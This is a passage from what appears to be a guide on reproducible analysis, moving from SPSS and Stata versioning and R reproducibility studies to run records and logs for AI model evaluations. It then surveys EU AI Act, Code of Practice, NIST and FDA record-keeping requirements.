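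A long analysis may also consist of several syntax files, with a main file that uses INSERT to run the others. Somebody can edit one of the others without changing the main file, so an archive needs all of them.

Text encoding is the rule a computer uses to turn stored bytes into letters. UTF-8, a common encoding, stores "ü" as two bytes. A program set to an older Windows encoding will read those bytes as two characters, so "Zürich" becomes "ZÃ¼rich", and a command that selects respondents whose city is "Zürich" will find none of them. SPSS has had a Unicode setting since release 16, and Unicode is now the default, but text files from other programs may still use another encoding. The analyst should name the encoding when reading a text file and check a few accented words afterwards.

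Extension commands, which users add to SPSS, depend on separate program code, often in Python or R. The syntax file contains the command's name and options but not that code. For example, Peck's reports on teachers in 19 countries need the extension that runs the same syntax on each file. A colleague without that extension will get an error, while one with a newer version may get a slightly different result and no error, which is harder to investigate.

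### Stata's version command

In SPSS, the user has to restore old behaviour one setting at a time, whereas Stata has a single command for this. If a do-file begins with "version 12", Stata 19 interprets the commands in it as Stata 12 would have. This also restores Stata 12's random number generator and sorting method, so the user doesn't have to know that the generator changed in version 14 and the sorting method in version 17.

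StataCorp gave the user control over those changes, because the user may have to reproduce the results. Stata takes the random-number generator from the version that the user typed or put in a do-file, and ignores ordinary version lines inside programs. Many Stata commands are themselves programs with their own version lines, some of them very old. If those lines determined the generator, a user of Stata 19 could get random numbers from a 1990s generator without knowing it.

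However, Cox warns in *Community-contributed programs and Stata version* that the command "emphatically is not a time machine". It cannot make an old copy of Stata behave like a new one. It does make a new copy follow the old interpretation where the two conflict, but Cox says that a user can be certain of getting the old results only by running the old version.

The Economic Journal Data Editor's *STATA Versioning* (2025) describes a paper on borrowing and remedial education in Tanzania whose results differed between versions of Stata. The paper's code correctly set "version 16" and all the random seeds. The data editor ran the same code and data in two isolated software environments, one with Stata 16 and one with Stata 18. Stata 16 reproduced the published table exactly, but Stata 18 gave noticeably different estimates and standard errors in two columns. The difference involved xporegress,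 a regression command built into Stata. The data editor doesn't know whether that command or some other part of Stata had changed.

We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, and StataCorp's command is still more convenient than anything SPSS users have in the settings above. But the paper's instructions also listed the version used, Stata 16, and that information turned out to be essential. SPSS users should likewise write down the exact version, even if they have set every option they can think of.

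### What happens when other people run the code

Two large studies tested whether shared code in the statistics language R would run at all. Their success rates may not apply to SPSS, because R users rely heavily on add-on packages, whereas most SPSS procedures come with the program.

Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, collected 9,078 R files from 2,109 sets of research materials in the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive. They tried each file in three versions of R and counted it as a success if it ran in any of them. Leaving out files that exceeded the time limit, 25 percent ran as the researchers had shared them. The team then used a program to remove folder names that existed only on the original computer, standardise the text encoding and install missing packages. This raised the success rate to 40 percent. (The abstract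 says that 56 percent of files still failed after this cleaning, but the counts in the results give 60 percent.)

Many of the failures were therefore easy to repair. Others appeared only after the first repair, for example when a package installed correctly but was the wrong version.

Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, studied 296 social science and psychology projects on another archive. The relevant files had disappeared from 32 of them. Of the remaining 264, all but three lacked a file listing the software they needed, so the team used a program to work this out from the code. Even with that help, only 119 of 460 scripts ran, or 26 percent. The most common causes of failure have close counterparts in SPSS:

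| Cause of failure in R | Share of failed scripts | A similar problem in SPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing package | 26.1% | A missing extension command |
| Invalid file or folder path | 19.1% | GET FILE with a folder on the analyst's own computer |
| Missing object or function | 18.2% | A variable that the analyst created by clicking OK and never pasted |

These two studies mainly measured whether the code finished, not whether it produced the published numbers. A run with the two-digit-year error would count as a success in both. Trisovic and colleagues did compare results with the originals for three sets of materials in which every file had run. The results mostly matched, but some decimals differed in one set, possibly because a package was no longer available.

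*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested whether published numbers could be reproduced. It began with a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals, published from 2009 to 2018. Only 144 had data available, and the research team obtained source data for 38 more. Of the 143 papers the team assessed, 54 percent were precisely reproducible and 74 percent were at least approximately so. The team could not check most of the 600 papers because it had no data for them.

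*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a project led by the Institute for Replication, reports a much higher figure. Its teams reproduced the published results 85 percent of the time in 110 recent articles. But all the articles came from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and the teams repaired broken paths and added missing packages before judging the result. Many files that failed in the R studies would have passed with this help. The project describes its sample as highly selective and its rate as a possible upper bound.

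Most of those 12 journals also employ a data editor, who checks the authors' materials before publication. The American Economic Association appointed its first in 2018, and Vilhuber (2022), who holds the post, reports that the association verified more than 1,000 articles in two years. It is hard to know how much these checks contribute to the high success rate, since strict journals may also attract more careful authors. Still, Trisovic and colleagues also found that code ran more often when it came from journals with stricter policies, and *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* found higher rates in journals that require data sharing.

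An SPSS user without a data editor can ask a colleague to run the archived files on a computer with a fresh installation and compare the output with the published tables. Setting that computer's clock forward several years first can show whether any ages change. The colleague should not have worked on the analysis, since someone who knows where a missing file is tends to supply it without noticing it was missing. An evaluator of AI models can test a log the same way, by asking someone who did not take part in the run to recalculate the score from the saved files alone.

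## What to record when an AI evaluation runs

A colleague can recalculate a score only if the evaluator saved the right files. Some of the information is available only during the run, so it matters when the evaluator records each item.

### Before, during and after the run

Verma recommends creating the run record before the model starts, because a record written afterwards can miss the condition that changed the score. Suppose the settings file for a test allows 1,024 tokens per reply, but the launch command overrides this with 256. Someone who fills in the record from the settings file a week later will write 1,024. A script that creates the record at launch can read the actual value, 256, from the harness.

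During the run, the harness should save every reply in full, with the ID of its test item, before any scorer processes it. The scorer then produces a separate result for each item, containing the extracted answer, the mark, the reason for any failure and the scorer's version. Verma also advises reading a small sample of correct, incorrect and unreadable replies before accepting the total. This check could catch the misread answer in the pencil problem.

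After the run, the evaluator completes the record with a hash of each file. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db32271. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a reader recalculates the hash of the outputs file and the result matches the record, the file is the one the evaluator hashed. If it doesn't match, the reader knows that something changed but not what. But someone who can replace both the file and the record can make them match again.

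In Verma's example of a run record, the hash of the chat template begins with e3b0c44298fc, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. Verma's values are only illustrative, but in a real record this would mean that the script had hashed an empty file instead of the template.

Verma suggests an automatic check that fails the run if a required field is missing, a hash does not lead to its file, or the scorer has no version. It should also reject a model version such as "main", because that label can point to different files over time. The evaluator stores the finished record beside the outputs and gives the run's ID with any published table.

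### Four layers of a run record

Verma divides the record into four layers:

| Layer | Main entries | What a reader can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Exact versions of the model, tokenizer, prompt and test items | What the evaluator tested |
| Software and hardware | Inference engine, software image, driver, graphics processors | The system that ran the model |
| Execution path | Numerical precision, caching, scheduling, temperature, output limit, seed | How the system computed the replies |
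| Scoring | Extractor, scorer, exclusions, method of averaging | How the replies became a score |

The identity layer has to include the chat template, which is the text a harness puts around each message to mark where the user's turn begins and ends. Models have different templates, so two models can receive different text for the same question. An evaluator comparing them can send identical text to both or use each model's own template. Verma accepts both designs but treats them as different experiments, so the record should state which one the evaluator used. It should also give the order of the items and any worked examples in the prompt.

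The record of the software layer needs the inference engine's version as well as its name, because two versions can run the same settings with different numerical code. The execution path includes behavior that may have been set by default, such as whether the engine reused cached calculations. Verma recommends recording the seed for every run, although at temperature zero the seed does not control differences caused by the cache or the numerical code.

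For the scoring layer, the record should state how missing results are treated, which is easy to overlook, so that readers don't have to infer it. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in which a judging model compares two models' answers to the same instructions. The paper reproduces the record of a real run with 30 instructions, in which one model had 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing results. The record gives that model's win rate as 0.143, which fits a rule that counts each tie as half a win and leaves out the missing results (4/28). Counting the missing results as losses would have given 0.133 (4/30).

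Here is a short record for the 200-item arithmetic test with the pencil problem. It follows Verma's layers, and all the values are invented.

```
run_id: shop-arithmetic-017
identity:
  model: Qwen/Qwen3-8B, revision 4f1c09e
  tokenizer: revision 4f1c09e
  chat_template_sha256: 91b7d2...
  prompt_template_sha256: 5d0ea3...
  test_items: revision 7, items 1-200 in order
software_and_hardware:
  engine: vLLM 0.11.0
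  software_image_sha256: c81f44...
  gpu: one H100, driver 550.90
execution_path:
  precision: bf16
  prefix_cache: off
  temperature: 0
  max_new_tokens: 1024
  seed: 0
scoring:
  extractor: answer_line, version 2
  scorer: exact match after normalization
  no_answer_found: mark as incorrect
  aggregate: mean of 200 marks
files:
  outputs_sha256: 0be6f9...
  marks_sha256: a37c15...
```

If a colleague runs the same test and gets 76 percent instead of 82, the two of them can compare their records line by line. If only the extractors differ, they can rescore both sets of outputs with one extractor and see whether the gap closes. If the engine versions differ, they will need to rerun the test.

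### How much an output limit can matter

The line "max_new_tokens: 1024" in the example sets the maximum length of a reply. Verma tested the effect of this limit with Qwen3-8B, a model with published weights, on the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Verma changed only the limit, keeping the same model, prompts and scoring rule and a temperature of zero.

| Limit in tokens | Score | Replies that reached the limit |
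|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The score of 0.08 percent is a single correct answer, and 93.18 percent is 1,229 correct answers. With a limit of eight tokens, the model rarely had room to write the answer, and the scorer marked unfinished replies incorrect. An evaluator who saw only the score would conclude that the model could not do arithmetic. The loop limit in SPSS can cause a similar error when it stops a count of a loan's months at 40.

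A limit of eight is an unlikely choice for this test, but 256 looks reasonable and still lowered the model's score by over 40 percentage points. The results at 256 also show why the record should include whether each reply reached the limit. About 538 replies finished within the limit, but 680 were marked correct, so at least 142 correct replies were cut off, presumably after the model had already given its answer and kept writing.

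Models that reason at length before answering need a higher token limit. Verma reran Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. The reasoning used all 256 tokens on average, leaving none for the answer, and the score was 8.4 percent. The record should therefore count reasoning and answer tokens separately where the format allows it.

Verma advises trying several limits on reply length with a separate set of items, raising the limit until almost no replies reach it and the score stops rising. The evaluator then reports the limit, the typical and longest reply lengths, the share of replies that reached the limit, and any other stopping rules.

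This share can differ greatly between models in the same comparison. Lushtaku and colleagues collected 4,207 replies from each of eight models. Only 0.1 percent of the replies from Olmo-3-7B reached the output limit, compared with 24.1 percent of those from EuroLLM-1.7B. EuroLLM-1.7B can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, so its limit was far lower than the 49,152 tokens allowed for most of the others. The team looked at replies that had reached a limit and found many so poor that more room might not have helped. Readers can take this into account because the team published the percentages.

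### Run records and replay bundles

The record for the arithmetic test contains only hashes of the prompts and replies, so nobody could rescore the run from the record alone. Verma therefore includes the raw outputs and item-level scores among the files to release with a result.

A replay bundle is for someone who wants the original text again, byte for byte. Besides the prompts, outputs and software image, Verma would put these in it:

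- the time and order in which requests reached the engine
- which requests the engine processed together
- the contents of the cache at the start
- the state of the random number generators
- for models that send each token to selected parts of the network, which parts they used

Ordinary settings do not include which requests were grouped together. A record may show that the engine used continuous batching, which adds new requests to a group as others finish, but the groups that actually formed depended on when each request arrived and how long each reply was.

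Recording settings adds almost no overhead. Making the engine repeatable, for example by keeping the groups fixed or switching off the cache, may slow it down, and Verma recommends measuring the slowdown first. For most evaluations, a run record and the full outputs are enough.

Verma's book does not include run records or raw outputs for its experiments. A reader can repeat the output-limit experiment from the description, but can't rescore the replies used to calculate the 93.18 percent figure.

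### What Inspect writes by default

Evaluators who use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, get much of this record automatically. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, a page of the framework's documentation, Inspect writes one log for each evaluation task, in a folder called "logs" unless the user chooses another. The main parts are as follows:

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
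| Specification | The task, model, test items, arguments, settings and software versions |
| Plan | The solvers and the settings for generating text |
| Samples | Each item's input, target, output, conversation and scores, and the events while the model worked on it |
| Results | The aggregate scores and the number of items completed |
| Statistics | Start and end times and the number of tokens used |

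For a model that acts over many turns, the events contain the execution trace.

The log also records the run's status. Inspect writes a log even if a run fails or someone interrupts it, so a reader should check that the status is "success" before using the score.

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the field-by-field reference, lists some details that an evaluator might not think to record. The specification holds both the task arguments the user typed and the complete set including defaults. It also gives the exact version of the code in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, and notes whether the folder contained changes that the user had not yet saved to Git. If it did, the recorded version may not be the code that ran. The specification does not include those changes, so evaluators should save their work to Git before they launch the run.

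Inspect also lets a user change some settings during a run. It keeps the original values and adds a list of the changes, with the time of each and, if known, who made it and why. If an evaluator removes the time limit halfway through because too many items are timing out, the original settings still show the limit, and a reader who doesn't look at the list will think it applied to every item. For each item, Inspect also notes when a different model answered instead of the intended one.

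By default, Inspect keeps the raw messages to and from the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. This saves storage, and UK AISI considers it enough to check that the right data is going out and coming back. The log still contains every item's input and output in Inspect's own format. But if someone later needs to check whether a particular request included the temperature setting, for example, the raw message will probably be missing. The option `--log-model-api` keeps every raw message and is a good choice for a run that others will audit.

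Inspect records request and response identifiers from several large providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whichever option the user chooses. It does not record request identifiers in batch mode. An evaluator can quote an identifier when asking the provider about a strange reply, but this helps only if the provider still has records of the call and is willing to check them.

Users can switch off parts of the log to save space. However, nobody can rescore the run without the detailed samples, and an outsider can't see which images the model was given unless the log includes them. Storage is less of a problem since version 0.3.206, which made logs of typical multi-turn tests about ten times smaller.

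The specification has places for package versions and for the isolated environment in which the model acts, but no dedicated fields for the graphics processor or its driver. An evaluator who runs a model locally has to add these details and can put them in the general metadata field.

### Exact commands and resolved defaults

JudgeArena writes a separate metadata file for each run. It includes the following:

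- the exact launch command
- the values of the main settings, including defaults
- the software versions and the version of the code
- hashes of the judge's two prompts and of the list of test items
- start and end times, and how often replies reached a limit
- the number of inputs, the aggregate results and a list of the other files with their sizes

The launch command and the list of settings are both useful to record. The command shows which values the user chose deliberately, and the list shows the values that applied. For example, a JudgeArena user can choose whether the judge sees each pair of answers in one order or in both, which matters because judging models may favour an answer for its position. If the user leaves this option out, the launch command doesn't show which method JudgeArena used. A reader could look up the default, but a later version might have a different one. The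 list of settings contains the default that was used, which programmers call a resolved default.

Defaults can also affect which test items are used. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets up an evaluation from a request in ordinary language. The system normally uses the test portion of a dataset, but TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, has none, so it used the validation portion and recorded the choice with its reason. If it had recorded only the dataset's name, a reader would have had to guess which portion it used.

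JudgeArena's hashes save space but give a reader less information than the original text would. If the hash of the judge's prompt differs between two runs, a reader knows someone changed the prompt but has to find both versions of the code to see how. The hash for the test items covers only their index numbers and ignores their order, so it can confirm that two runs used items 1 to 30 but would not change if someone corrected the wording of item 12. An Inspect log contains the text of each item, so a reader could see the correction.

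The file sizes help a reader notice an incomplete run, but they are weaker evidence than the file hashes Verma recommends. Someone could change a win rate from 0.143 to 0.943 without changing the size of the file.

Keeping the exact command carries a small risk. If a user types a password or an API key in it, the record and every shared copy will contain it, so supplying passwords and keys another way is safer. Inspect leaves certain web addresses out of its logs to avoid the same risk.

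The metadata that Lushtaku and colleagues record is not enough to reconstruct every evaluation fully, although they write that it is. They acknowledge in their limitations section that some calculations on graphics processors vary between runs and that hosted models can change. In their comparison of eight models, the judge itself ran on a hosted service.

*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest claim for a similar feature. Its software, AuditKIT, calculates one SHA-256 hash from the model's identity, the data, the scoring methods and the settings, which the paper calls "a configuration identifier, not a reproducibility certificate". AuditKIT can skip a run if it already has results with the same hash, which saves money. For a hosted model, though, it could reuse results from before the provider changed the model.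 Anyone checking for such changes should make sure the software calls the model again.

### Counterparts in SPSS

Most of these items have a rough equivalent in SPSS:

| SPSS | AI evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax file | Task file with the solver and scorer | The task file may depend on much more code, so the record needs its exact version |
| Journal | Events in the log | The journal can omit results, but the log must contain the model's outputs |
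| Runtime values | Launch arguments and resolved defaults | They often include the name of the model |
| Data file | Test items and targets | The model's outputs are also data if someone wants to rescore them |
| Program version | Versions of the harness, engine and other packages | Several programs can affect the score |
| Seed | Seed, with the temperature | The same seed may not give the same text |
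| No counterpart | Version of the tested model | SPSS commands do not call a separate model that can change on its own |
| No counterpart | Judging model, with its version, prompt and settings | SPSS calculates its results by fixed rules |
| No counterpart | Provider's hidden settings | An SPSS user runs the program and can print its settings |
| No counterpart | Provider's request identifiers | An SPSS analysis normally needs no outside company |

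The categories in the table can overlap. IBM gives an example of an SPSS command file that contains both the data and the commands, and a small AI evaluation can likewise have its questions written into the task file. The version of that file then identifies both the task and the questions.

Neither kind of record is complete without some effort. For example, a syntax file does not normally include the program version. An SPSS user can record it by running SHOW LIC., the command IBM recommends for finding the version and installed modules, and saving the output with the analysis.

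A missing runtime value can cause more trouble in an evaluation than in an SPSS production job. IBM's *Runtime values* warns users not to run a production job silently if a symbol has no default and the launch command doesn't supply a value. With Inspect's model-based scorer, a user who forgets to name a judge still gets a normal-looking score, because the tested model grades itself. A reader should check which model did the grading in the log's specification, which includes the scorers and any models assigned to special roles.

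For a judging model, Verma would record the version, the prompt, the generation settings and the order in which it sees the answers. The log would then hold most of the same entries for the judge as for the tested model. An evaluator should also keep the judge's full replies, since a mark alone doesn't show whether the judge misunderstood the question or the scorer misread the reply.

The evaluator can't record settings that the provider hides, which can include the numerical precision, the version of the inference engine and any instructions that the provider adds to the prompt. The evaluator can write "unknown" in those fields. If they are left blank, a later reader may think that the fields did not apply or that someone forgot to fill them in. AuditKIT similarly counts an item as unscored, instead of giving it a zero, when it lacks the evidence to judge it.

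## What laws, standards and reporting guides ask for

European law contains two easily confused duties: logging what an AI system does while people use it, and documenting how a system or model performed in tests. For software that ranks job applications, an operating log might show that it ranked a certain applicant 41st at 9:14 on a Tuesday, which the applicant's lawyer would want to know. An evaluation record might show how often the software's rankings of 1,000 old applications agreed with those of experienced recruiters, which would help an employer decide whether to buy it.

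### Logging a system in use

Article 12 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI for recruitment and AI in some products that must pass safety checks. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in practice.

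Article 12 lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person's face in footage of a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. A national authority can see the provider's logs if it gives reasons for its request. None of these articles requires anyone to be able to rerun the system on the logged inputs.

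The logging rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 12 and 19. But the European Commission may limit these duties for AI in some regulated products where existing product law gives at least the same protection. It has until August 2, 2027, to specify which systems and duties are affected.

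One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a note last updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems appeared that month. It covers quality management, and the others are still in development. Providers therefore have little guidance besides the Act itself on what a compliant log looks like.

According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, companies typically log inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is too little when people and AI systems work together, since many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved a ranking, but not whether the recruiter had looked at it. Most of these entries would also be useful in an evaluation log. But an operating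 log normally has no targets or marks, because nobody has written down the right answer when a real application arrives.

### Documenting tests of a high-risk system

Providers of high-risk systems must also document their tests. Annex IV to the Act requires this documentation to include the testing procedures, the test data, the metrics, the test logs, and dated test reports signed by the people responsible. Providers must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market and show it to national authorities on request. The test logs for the recruitment software could therefore outlast its operating logs by more than nine years.

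The Act does not define a test log, so one company might keep every prompt, reply and setting, while another keeps only a list of scores and considers that enough. Someone could rescore the first company's test years later, but not the second's. The Act doesn't require either company to be able to rerun the test. Smaller companies may provide the documentation in a simplified form, and the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to create a template for it.

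### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Article 53 requires providers to document how they tested the model and the results. It exempts free, open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

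Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Annex XI requires a detailed description of their evaluation strategies, including the results, criteria and metrics. It doesn't mention the prompts or the model's replies, so a provider's description could be long and accurate without letting anyone rescore the test.

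Article 53 sets no retention period for the documentation. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who has to keep a copy for ten years after the model's release. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the documentation.

The Commission has also been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also restrict a model, have it recalled and fine the provider.

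This power comes closer than any other in the Act to a right to rerun an evaluation. But the Act does not require the provider to keep the model snapshot, harness and inference engine it used in the original test. If the AI Office tests the current model and gets a lower score than the provider reported, it may be unable to tell whether the original score was wrong or the model has changed.

### The EU Code of Practice

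The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detailed instructions. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to European Parliament Research, only harmonised standards bring a legal presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

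Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. For the evaluations, the report has to include:

- all results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- the tasks, the way the company ran and scored them, and what it did to bring out the model's full abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
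- any execution traces that materially affect the understanding of a risk

Five samples show a reader what the test was like, but they are a weak check on the scoring. If a faulty extraction rule misread 10 of the 200 replies in the arithmetic test, there is a 77 percent chance that five random replies would include none of those 10. The AI Office may ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and with 60 replies that chance falls to about 3 percent. A company that had deleted the replies after calculating the score could not supply them, so in practice signatories need to keep the full outputs, although the Code does not include this requirement.

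The Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model's release. They must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessment, but may leave these records in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks. This saves work but makes it easier to lose a file without noticing. As part of their duties to monitor a model in use, signatories must also keep information about serious incidents for at least five years.

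Signatories send the AI Office the Model Report by the time of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the signatory is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

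A signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, which helps keep the test questions secret. The evaluators may therefore have the only copy of the log, and they cannot count on the signatory to replace it.

The Code requires full evaluations to be reproducible, in much the same sense as the National Academies committee uses the word. A signatory can demonstrate this, for example, by having outsiders reproduce the result or by giving the AI Office the data, code and a description of the computing environment. The Code also accepts the use of public APIs and tools as possible evidence, but this is much weaker because a public tool can still produce a different result on a second run.

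The Code requires that evaluation teams have enough computing power for reruns at the time of the original test, but not that the same run still be possible ten years later. The reproducibility requirement does not cover the quick, often automated tests that companies run between full assessments.

The Code requires a company that updates its Model Report to add a version number, the date, and an explanation of what changed and why. It does not require a similar audit trail for the logs behind the report, so an edited output file might go unrecorded even though a corrected score would appear in the list of changes.

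### Voluntary guidance

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published an initial public draft of a guide to automated tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. It wants evaluators to adopt the practices voluntarily, and says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

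The draft is therefore not binding, and finalising it would not in itself make it binding. An evaluator has to follow it only if something else requires it, such as a contract with a customer. A contract could be a good way to make the advice mandatory, because the parties can also agree how long to keep the outputs and who may see them.

Guidance published in July by the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated evaluations, but not how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools or acts over many steps. Many of its practices still apply to agentic evaluations, but it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents for those. An evaluator running the flag-finding test from Inspect's examples would therefore need a second guide to cover, for example, the isolated machine in which the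 model works.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines advice from 52 papers on evaluation practice with interviews of 12 people who work on evaluations or policy. Its framework, released in June, covers an evaluation from design to publication. The part on execution includes items on adaptations, differences between runs, and "Run logging & reproducibility capture", which concerns the run as the evaluator carried it out.

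The team also built software that fills in the cards from public sources. It collects details of the test, the model and the run, and can use Inspect logs that someone has converted and added to a public repository. Each score has a path showing its benchmark, subset and metric. In the team's example, the path shows that a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, so it isn't directly comparable with a score on the whole of MATH.

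Evaluators don't have to complete every field. The team argues that long forms duplicate work and that people have rarely adopted them, so even a partly completed card should be useful. The software also leaves out most decisions that evaluators don't normally publish, including pilot runs. A card describes only the published run, so it is closer to an SPSS syntax file than to the journal.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric were reported without at least one basic setting, such as the temperature, the output limit or the prompt template. Verma's experiment with the output limit shows how serious such an omission can be.

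The team also looked at results that both a model's developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders' reports contained 16.6 percent of the settings, and the developers' contained none. These figures cover only information in the public sources. Some evaluators may have complete unpublished logs, but those don't help a reader trying to understand why two scores differ.

Readers usually cannot compare scores between organisations, because 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the team's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

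### A conference checklist

Researchers who publish an evaluation may also have to complete a checklist. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. In the 2025 version, authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and give a short justification. One question is whether the paper contains enough information to reproduce its main results, even if the authors do not share their code. Others cover the experimental settings, the computing resources, and access to data and code. Authors who share their code should include the exact command and describe the environment needed to run it.

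For papers on closed models, the checklist allows limited access to the model, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results. A full log of the outputs could be one way to do this, since readers could at least rescore them. But the checklist doesn't require such a log or set a retention period. Authors may also answer no if they explain why. They must include the checklist to submit a paper, but most of its contents are up to them and the reviewers.

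### An older rule for electronic records

The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has set stricter rules for electronic records in regulated medical research since 1997. It applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as those from many drug trials. The software must create a time-stamped audit trail whenever someone enters, changes or deletes information in a record, and a change must not hide the earlier information.

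If a nurse enters a patient's blood pressure as 180 and corrects it to 108 the next morning, the database can show 108, but the audit trail must keep the original 180 and the time of the correction. An inspector can then ask whether the nurse mistyped the number or somebody changed an inconvenient result. An ordinary SPSS journal would not meet this standard.

Part 11 requires the organisation to keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and to let the FDA review and copy it. The organisation must also validate the software by showing that it works accurately and consistently and that users can detect invalid or altered records. Part 11 doesn't require anyone to repeat the statistical analysis. The FDA said in 2003 guidance that it would use discretion in enforcing several of these requirements, including the audit trail requirement, but would continue to enforce the underlying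 rules on records.

An AI evaluator could apply the same principle to scores. If a better extractor changes a score from 0 to 1, the log would keep both scores, the time of the change and the extractor's version. None of the AI texts above requires this for individual scores.

### The requirements compared

| Text | What to record | How long to keep it | Who may see it | Must a rerun be possible? | Legal force |
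|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events while a high-risk system is in use | At least six months | National authorities, on a reasoned request | No rule | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Test methods, data, metrics, logs and signed reports for a high-risk system | Ten years after release | National authorities, on request | No rule | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
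| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Testing and results for general-purpose models, with more detail for those with systemic risk | No general period | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No rule, but the Commission may run its own tests | Binding since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Evaluation methods, results and at least five samples per evaluation | Ten years after release for the description, no stated period for full outputs | AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Full evaluations must be reproducible, but no rule on keeping old models available | Voluntary to sign |
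| NIST AI 800-2, initial public draft | Recommended practices for automated tests | No binding period | No binding rule | No binding rule | Voluntary |
| Evaluation Cards | Details of the test, model, settings and results | No period | Anyone | No, but the card flags missing settings | Voluntary |
| NeurIPS checklist, 2025 | Information needed to reproduce the main results, or a reason for omitting it | No period | Reviewers and readers | Other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results | Condition of submission |
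| 21 CFR Part 11 | Time-stamped entries, changes and deletions in electronic records | At least as long as the record itself | FDA | No rule | Binding in the US, with discretion in enforcement |

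## Using a log to rescore or rerun an evaluation

Someone who doubts an evaluation score can check it from the log in several ways. Reading the log or recalculating the average requires no model. Rescoring the stored replies with a fixed rule also takes little computation, while a full rerun can take as much as the original test. It makes sense to start with the least demanding check that could settle the doubt.

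### Reading the log and recalculating the average

Inspect saves its logs in a compact binary format by default, so they can't be read in a text editor. `inspect log dump` prints a log as plain text, and `inspect view` opens an interactive viewer. For large logs, UK AISI recommends reading only a summary of each item where possible, because this is much faster. The summary includes the input, target and mark but omits images and the scorer's explanation. To see why the scorer rejected an answer to the pencil problem, a reader needs the full entry.

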